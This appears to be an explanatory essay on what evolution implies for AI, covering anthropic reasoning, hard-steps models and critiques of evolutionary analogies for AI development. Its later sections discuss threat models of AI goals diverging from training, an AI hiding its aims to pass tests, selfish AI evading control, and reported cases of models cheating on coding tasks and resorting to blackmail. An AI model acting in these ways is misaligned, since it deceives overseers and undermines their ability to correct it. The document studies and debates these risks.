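Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People could exist on a planet without sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on ours. Its presence is therefore evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The presence of intelligence may not be evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because any observer would have to be intelligent.

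### Two ways to reason about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. The two leading approaches are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Under SIA, you also treat your existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

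Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you find that your room number is ten or lower. The table shows how likely you should consider heads:

| | Before you see your room number | After you see it is 1 to 10 |
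|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

With SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. A low number then favours heads, because everyone has a low number after heads and only 1% do after tails. With SIA, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. A low number then makes the two equally likely, since ten people have one either way.

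The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose there are a thousand planets with life, and you initially give equal probability to two theories. On the "easy" theory a hundred of them produce a civilisation, and on the "hard" theory one does. With SSA and a reference class of civilisations, your existence leaves the theories equally likely, because under either theory every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. With SIA, if civilisations are the same size, the easy theory becomes a hundred times as likely as the hard one. If the hard theory allows only one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, SIA makes the easy theory about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, which would outweigh any evidence biologists could collect.

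SIA therefore saves the evolutionary argument, but many people think it does so too easily, because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one, which is hard to accept. Supporters can point to cases where similar reasoning is plainly right. Suppose a radio show tosses a coin and calls one random telephone number after heads or a hundred after tails. If your phone rings, tails is about a hundred times as likely as heads. Whether this example supports SIA depends on whether existing is like receiving that call. One difference is that you were already a listener before the toss, and might or might not have been called, whereas nobody is there beforehand to learn whether they will exist.

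However, SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that theirs took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If it were very common, other civilisations might have reached Earth before us. Without SIA, the remaining evidence is less decisive, but it reveals more about which parts of the task were difficult.

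### What octopuses and crows add

Extraordinary luck might explain a trait that evolved only once among our ancestors, but it probably doesn't explain one that evolved several times, because observers need the trait to evolve only once. Biologists call the repeated, independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps forty times.

Several kinds of animal evolved considerable intelligence separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems and use tools. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket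 of food out of a tube.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from simple nervous systems to this level was probably not exceedingly hard. This matters for AI because engineers already have computers and don't need to evolve cells. One limit on this conclusion is that octopus brains may work in a way that could never be developed into something like a human brain, much as chess programs beat people but are of little use for anything else. Another is that all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, which may have been lucky to have neurons that could form large brains. Eyes give some reason to suspect a shared advantage like this, because they all use related light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor.

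Convergence also gives little evidence of how hard the last step was, from crows or apes to people. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that estimates of the number of alien civilisations often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off event. But the first species to build a civilisation may prevent others from doing the same by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. Every civilisation would then be alone on its planet, even if the last step was easy.

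### Hard steps and the time that remains

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival might be evidence of how unlikely it was. Intelligence took about half of the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years to appear. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than this, we should have appeared early in Earth's history. If it typically took about as long as stars last, that would be a coincidence, because Carter saw no reason for the two timescales to be related. He therefore preferred the view that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than planets have. On the few planets where it does evolve, it must do so within the time available, and probably fairly late.

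In Carter's model, evolution has to pass through several essential steps in order. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a step as hard if it is against the odds within the time allowed. Easy steps take so little time that the model can ignore them. Suppose there are *n* hard steps, and step *i* has a small constant chance *aᵢ* of happening per year once the one before it is complete. The probability of completing all of them within *T* years is then approximately

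*a*₁*a*₂…*aₙ* × *Tⁿ*/*n*!

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) mentions cancer as a similar process, because it typically requires six or seven hard mutations. If six are needed, doubling the time available multiplies the risk by about 2⁶, or 64.

The difficulties *aᵢ* affect how many planets succeed, but they cancel out when we look only at the successful ones. On those planets, the steps are spread over the habitable period like *n* points placed at random. On average, step number *m* happens at

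*mT*/(*n* + 1)

Suppose a planet is habitable for 5.7 billion years and evolution there must complete two steps, one that takes 100 billion years on average and one that takes 10 trillion. Only about one planet in 60,000 completes both. On those that do, the steps happen after 1.9 and 3.8 billion years on average, even though one is a hundred times harder than the other.

This means that the history of a successful planet can't reveal how hard the hard steps were. It can still limit how many there were. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about another billion years, much sooner than Carter first assumed, so intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through the habitable period. With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8ⁿ:

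| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing in the first 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Seven hard steps would not be surprising, but a hundred are practically ruled out. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence against the idea that luck continuously sped up the evolution of intelligence for billions of years.

Several hard steps are also unlikely to have happened close together. Suppose there were five, and the last was the emergence of humans. The other four could have happened at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Most hard steps therefore probably happened long before there were brains, so they matter little to AI engineers.

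One kind of luck would not show up in either the timing or the evidence from other animals. Suppose simple nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, but only one design in a million can later evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever design comes first prevents the others from becoming established. Most planets would then never produce a human-level brain. On the others, the timetable would look ordinary and there would be many clever animals, all descended from the same lucky ancestor. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calls such events "try-once" steps, and they do not increase the exponent of *T*.

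Even if evolution needed luck, a designer would need less of it, because they could save a simulated world after each successful step and restart from there. This is cumulative selection applied to whole histories instead of letters in a phrase. It works only if the designer can recognise a successful step before the later ones are complete, which might be impossible with an early nervous system.

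### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. They focus on five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and humans. These events are fairly evenly spaced and each seems to have happened only once, as Carter's model predicts.

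However, an event can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have made the same step and died out. The capture of photosynthetic bacteria that gave algae and plants their chloroplasts happened more than a billion years ago, and for a long time it seemed to have happened only once. Biologists then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured such bacteria separately, some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

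The first lineage to take an evolutionary step can also prevent others from repeating it. Early life may have outcompeted any new life that began to form, and it later added oxygen to the atmosphere, which would have stopped life from starting again in the same way.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the time it took for Earth to become suitable for us. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53 to 59% as much oxygen as in today's air. The atmosphere seems to have reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. If so, there was a reason for the long delay, which Carter found hard to think of, and intelligence could be likely to evolve once conditions allow it. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, because otherwise the improbable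 steps would be geological instead of biological.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that such delays matter but keeps the hard steps. If changes to the planet block progress for a total of Δ years, the steps have to fit into the remaining *T* − Δ years, and the last one happens on average at

(*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1)

If the habitable period lasts 5.7 billion years and there were no delays, our arrival 80% of the way through it fits best with four hard steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to between two and three. Watson suggests that these steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

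Astronomers may be able to test part of this disagreement. If photosynthesis that produces oxygen was a hard step, they should almost never find oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life on other planets. If there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. We would learn little from either result about the step from animals to humans, which matters most for AI. Watson notes that the air has been breathable for some 400 million years, yet no other species that we know of has built a technological civilisation, and a lack of oxygen cannot explain this. Mills and colleagues reply that nearly all the abilities behind human technology exist to some degree in other animals, and that humans may have driven out relatives, such as the Neanderthals, who had similar intelligence.

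If the step from animal to human intelligence was hard, we can learn little from evolution's success about how difficult that step is. Language models can't settle the question, because they learn from text written by humans, who had already taken that step.

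## Objections to treating evolution as a model of how AI is built

Even if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, evolution may be a poor guide to how people will produce it. Writers on AI have used evolution to predict how developers will reach human-level AI, how suddenly its abilities will grow, and what goals it will have. Each prediction assumes that AI development shares some feature of natural selection, and critics dispute these assumptions.

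### Who designs the learning algorithm

Training an AI involves two algorithms. When developers train a network to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network. The inner algorithm is the network itself, which takes the screen as input and outputs moves. Evolution has the same two layers, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one. People who take this parallel seriously often expect developers to run a huge automated search that ends with a general intelligence nobody designed or understands.

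Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks this is unlikely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work out unfamiliar subjects for itself, as people do.) Natural selection built the brain's learning algorithm from nothing, whereas people write learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes therefore compares the genome with the engineers' code:

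| Human intelligence | Pac-Man player |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the network |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What the trained network does |

This table has no row for evolution because engineers do the design work that evolution would do. Byrnes accepts that they may use an automated search to choose settings, such as the number of layers, but even then people have done most of the design.

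One of his arguments is that people who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations. He also argues that automated search suits algorithms that are quick to test and too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits this description, because it runs thousands of times a second and needs detailed knowledge of what objects look like. A learning algorithm does not, because it works by fairly simple principles and one test can take weeks on a supercomputer. If each trial took a month and showed only whether the new version beat the old one, ten years of trials in sequence would yield 120 bits, about as much as 15 characters of text.

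Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by searching through neural networks to run slowly. A network might imitate a memory by multiplying matrices, which takes far more computation than using the chip's own memory. Nobody could fix this without understanding what the network was doing.

These arguments are weaker against searches that evolve code. AlphaEvolve produces ordinary programs, which use a computer's memory in the normal way, and it has made some expert-written code faster. A search can also run trials in parallel and test candidates on small problems first. AutoML-Zero and a later search that used language models found working learning rules, though no fundamentally new ones.

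The learning inside trained models is a more serious challenge, because gradient descent produced it rather than an engineer. A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do some of this, but doubted that the ability would go far. He asked how training could reward a model both for having knowledge and for acquiring it, since a model that already knows a textbook gains nothing by reading it.

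Ordinary text provides at least part of the answer. No amount of training can teach a model the names of the characters in a new story, so it will predict the later pages better if it learns from the earlier ones. Byrnes's other doubt was that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Systems can partly get round this limit by storing results outside the model, as AlphaEvolve does in its database of programs.

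AI systems now also do some of the design work. AlphaEvolve's language models can rewrite the method for training another network, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code. This undermines Byrnes's expectation that people will directly invent and understand the learning algorithm behind AGI. But it doesn't make the comparison with evolution hold, because the changes a language model proposes using what it learned about programming are more like an engineer's edits than random mutations.

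Byrnes's objection therefore counts against the prediction that a blind search like nature's will produce AGI. It does not affect the argument from problem difficulty, because that argument does not depend on which method engineers use.

### What died with each generation

Some writers also treat evolution as evidence that AI could improve suddenly. Animals' abilities grew slowly for hundreds of millions of years. Humans then went from stone tools to Moon landings in a tiny fraction of that time, with little change to their brains. In 2022 Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that AI would take a similar "sharp left turn". Its abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields, but whatever had made it behave as its developers wanted would not work in those fields.

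Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn disappears when they die because natural selection passes on only genes. Humans came to pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Natural selection adjusts the species' genes once in that time. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

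AI developers don't throw learning away like this, because they put most of their computing into training one large model, which keeps what it learns. They also train smaller models to help plan the large one, but these need little computing. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little by comparison because, as Pope points out, each leading model uses far more computing than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the latest, so reusing their training would save little. Nothing in AI development resembles the billionfold gain that culture made possible.

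Pope explains well how AI training differs from evolution, but his account of human history has a gap. By his own arithmetic, a species needs to preserve only about a billionth of what it learns for its culture to keep pace with its genes. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching older ones, yet no other species has had a cultural explosion, so the ability to pass on some knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Language, fire and large-scale cooperation may all have mattered, and nobody knows how much each contributed. This is a problem for Pope because his conclusion that evolution is irrelevant to AI forecasts is conditional on our understanding what caused the human jump.

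Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes argues that progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. An AI that could do this in every field might go far beyond human knowledge.

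Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so they can find and build on good ideas where proofs can be checked. Their judgement of ideas is harder to assess in fields such as philosophy or military strategy, which have no such check.

Pope allows that AI could still improve very quickly, either by speeding up AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects these processes to be less abrupt than the rise of culture. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (Mowshowitz, 2023) argues that both closely resemble culture, since people also work out how to teach each other and produce material to teach from. If many copies of an AI could do human-level research at machine speed, Mowshowitz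 would expect vast superintelligence within a few years at most, which is sudden enough to matter. This is a serious argument, but it rests on what AIs could do as researchers and does not depend on evidence from evolution.

Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would have had less reason to expect a jump in AI, so the jump in human abilities must be some evidence for one. He is right as long as the cause of the human jump is uncertain. If we knew the cause and knew that AI training lacked it, the human jump would provide very little evidence about AI. The two therefore disagree partly about how well anyone understands the rise of human culture.

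A comment on Pope's essay suggests a closer parallel with newer language models, which can write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model may work out a great deal in one chain and lose it when the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Another comment replies that developers can train the model on its reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also starts each task with everything its earlier training taught it. AI systems may therefore lose some of what they work out, but probably a much smaller share than animals do.

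### What evolved minds want

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception, and few try to have as many children as possible. Many writers infer from this that an AI may not pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques would almost certainly lead to human extinction (*IABIED Book Review*, 2026).

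The book's main example is food. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce. People now like ice cream, which did not exist then, and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, in Robin Hanson's paraphrase (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025), that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in very different circumstances.

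*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts that a selection process can produce a mind whose goals differ from what the process selects for, because humans are an example and one example is enough to show that this is possible. But a single example can't establish the stronger conclusion that trained AIs will almost certainly have goals very different from the ones their developers intended, particularly if AI training works differently from evolution.

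*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of endangering the world. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and the brain has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one bit per connection, the brain would hold over 12,000 times as much information as the genome, although nobody knows how much a connection stores. Genes can therefore give people a taste for sugar, but they can't specify most of what an adult believes or wants.

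Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent has more in common with upbringing than with evolution, because gradient descent and upbringing both act directly on the network that produces behaviour. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

Natural selection also couldn't favour early humans who valued genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. No one could value it more than anyone else did, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. Language models, by contrast, learn about human aims from their training text, and gradient descent can then strengthen any tendency to act on those aims.

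These differences seriously undermine the strong conclusion, but the weak one holds even if upbringing is the better comparison. The brain learns partly from reward signals, such as the pleasure of eating, yet most people do not make reward their only aim. Byrnes says, for example, that he does not want to take cocaine, even though it would strongly trigger those signals. The goals people learn are related to what rewarded them but not identical to it.

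Some critics deny that humans have abandoned genetic fitness. According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that humanity has not died out, most people still want children, and our descendants may one day spread through the universe. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that, for natural selection, genes are heritable traits rather than particular molecules. On this view, someone who wants people like themselves to exist in the future wants to pass on their genes.

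It is still hard to describe people as maximising their fitness. Birth rates in most countries are too low to keep the population stable, and men don't spend their life savings to donate sperm. A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that people have far more children than they would by chance, but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as success depends on how closely people's behaviour needs to match fitness maximisation.

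Byrnes's version of the comparison avoids this dispute. He imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. Ev gives them drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and checks that these work well in Africa at that time. When she returns today, she finds birth control, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. Nobody can say whether she would be disappointed, because she is fictional and could have had many different aims. But she would certainly be surprised, because people used their intelligence to create conditions she had never tested.

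This story is a better model of AI development because Ev, like a developer, chooses the drives deliberately, so the objection that nobody trains AI by natural selection doesn't apply. Its weak point is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and correct them. *A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) concludes from this that the danger depends on how closely someone supervises the learning.

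Refuting the comparison with evolution would refute only part of the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to resist, and that their methods must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, giving developers chances to find and fix problems. Evolution can't help settle this disagreement, because nothing in natural selection corresponds to developers inspecting a mind and trying to correct its goals.

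AI systems now provide direct evidence as well. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution today with estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of past wars, when reports from that war are available. The direct evidence is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks and another that resorted to blackmail as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and blackmail are very human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but cheating on an assigned task is still evidence for the weak conclusion, and that evidence does not depend on biology.

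### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, whether or not training resembles evolution. Boudry and Friederich set out his reasoning and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*. AI systems differ from each other, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems, which satisfies Lewontin's three principles. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, so Hendrycks expects it to do the same in AI. He thinks companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and seek power.

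Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's principles, but point out that dog breeding can too. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selfishness is the usual result only when selection is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses which individuals reproduce. They therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection", a broad one that includes breeding and a narrow one that excludes it. Hendrycks treats the distinction as unimportant because biologists don't need it to decide whether a population is evolving, but it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

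Another objection draws on Godfrey-Smith's view that populations can be more or less Darwinian. AI development is less Darwinian than most biological evolution because companies copy ideas from their competitors and engineers make large, planned changes. Copying is a weak reason, since bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria and still evolve. Planning is a much stronger reason, especially when people also decide which systems to keep.

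Human control doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Competition could also push companies to release systems that none of them would otherwise have chosen. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts penalised accidents. These examples are encouraging, but engineers understood aircraft and reactors well enough to work out why they failed, and they understand neural networks much less well. Boudry and Friederich point out that animal breeders managed without knowing about genes. But a breeder can live with a dog for years before breeding from it, while developers have to judge an AI largely by tests.

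An AI that understood those tests might hide its real aims to pass them. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish to do so. Natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

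Charles Ofria's experiment in Avida shows that selecting against a trait can instead produce a population that conceals it. His digital organisms evolved to get round a test of how fast they copied themselves. They had no aims to hide, so evasion can evolve without hidden aims if the test is imperfect. The experiment is not a pure case of breeding, because the organisms copied themselves, and Ofria eventually noticed the problem and solved it.

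Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim. If AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision, blind selection could make them selfish. Such systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. That would make evolution a worse guide to what they would become, but it would not necessarily make them safer.

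The table shows how well the main inferences hold up. It omits how much computation evolution used and how much its results depended on luck, which are separate reasons to doubt the first inference.

| Inference from evolution | Objection | Does the inference survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build intelligent machines | People design learning algorithms instead of evolving them | Yes, because engineers can use any method |
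| Speed: AI's abilities will jump as humans' did | AI training keeps what each model learns | Only in part; a jump would need another cause, such as AI doing AI research |
| Method: a blind search will design AGI | People, and now AI systems, design learning algorithms with some understanding of them | No, although automated search may contribute |
| Goals: an AI's goals can differ from its training objective | Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, while selection changes only genes | Yes, as an example of what can happen |
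| Goals: an AI's goals will almost certainly be very different from those intended | The same | Not without further arguments |
| Goals: competition will make AI selfish | People choose which systems to copy | Only if people lose control of copying or select with poor tests |
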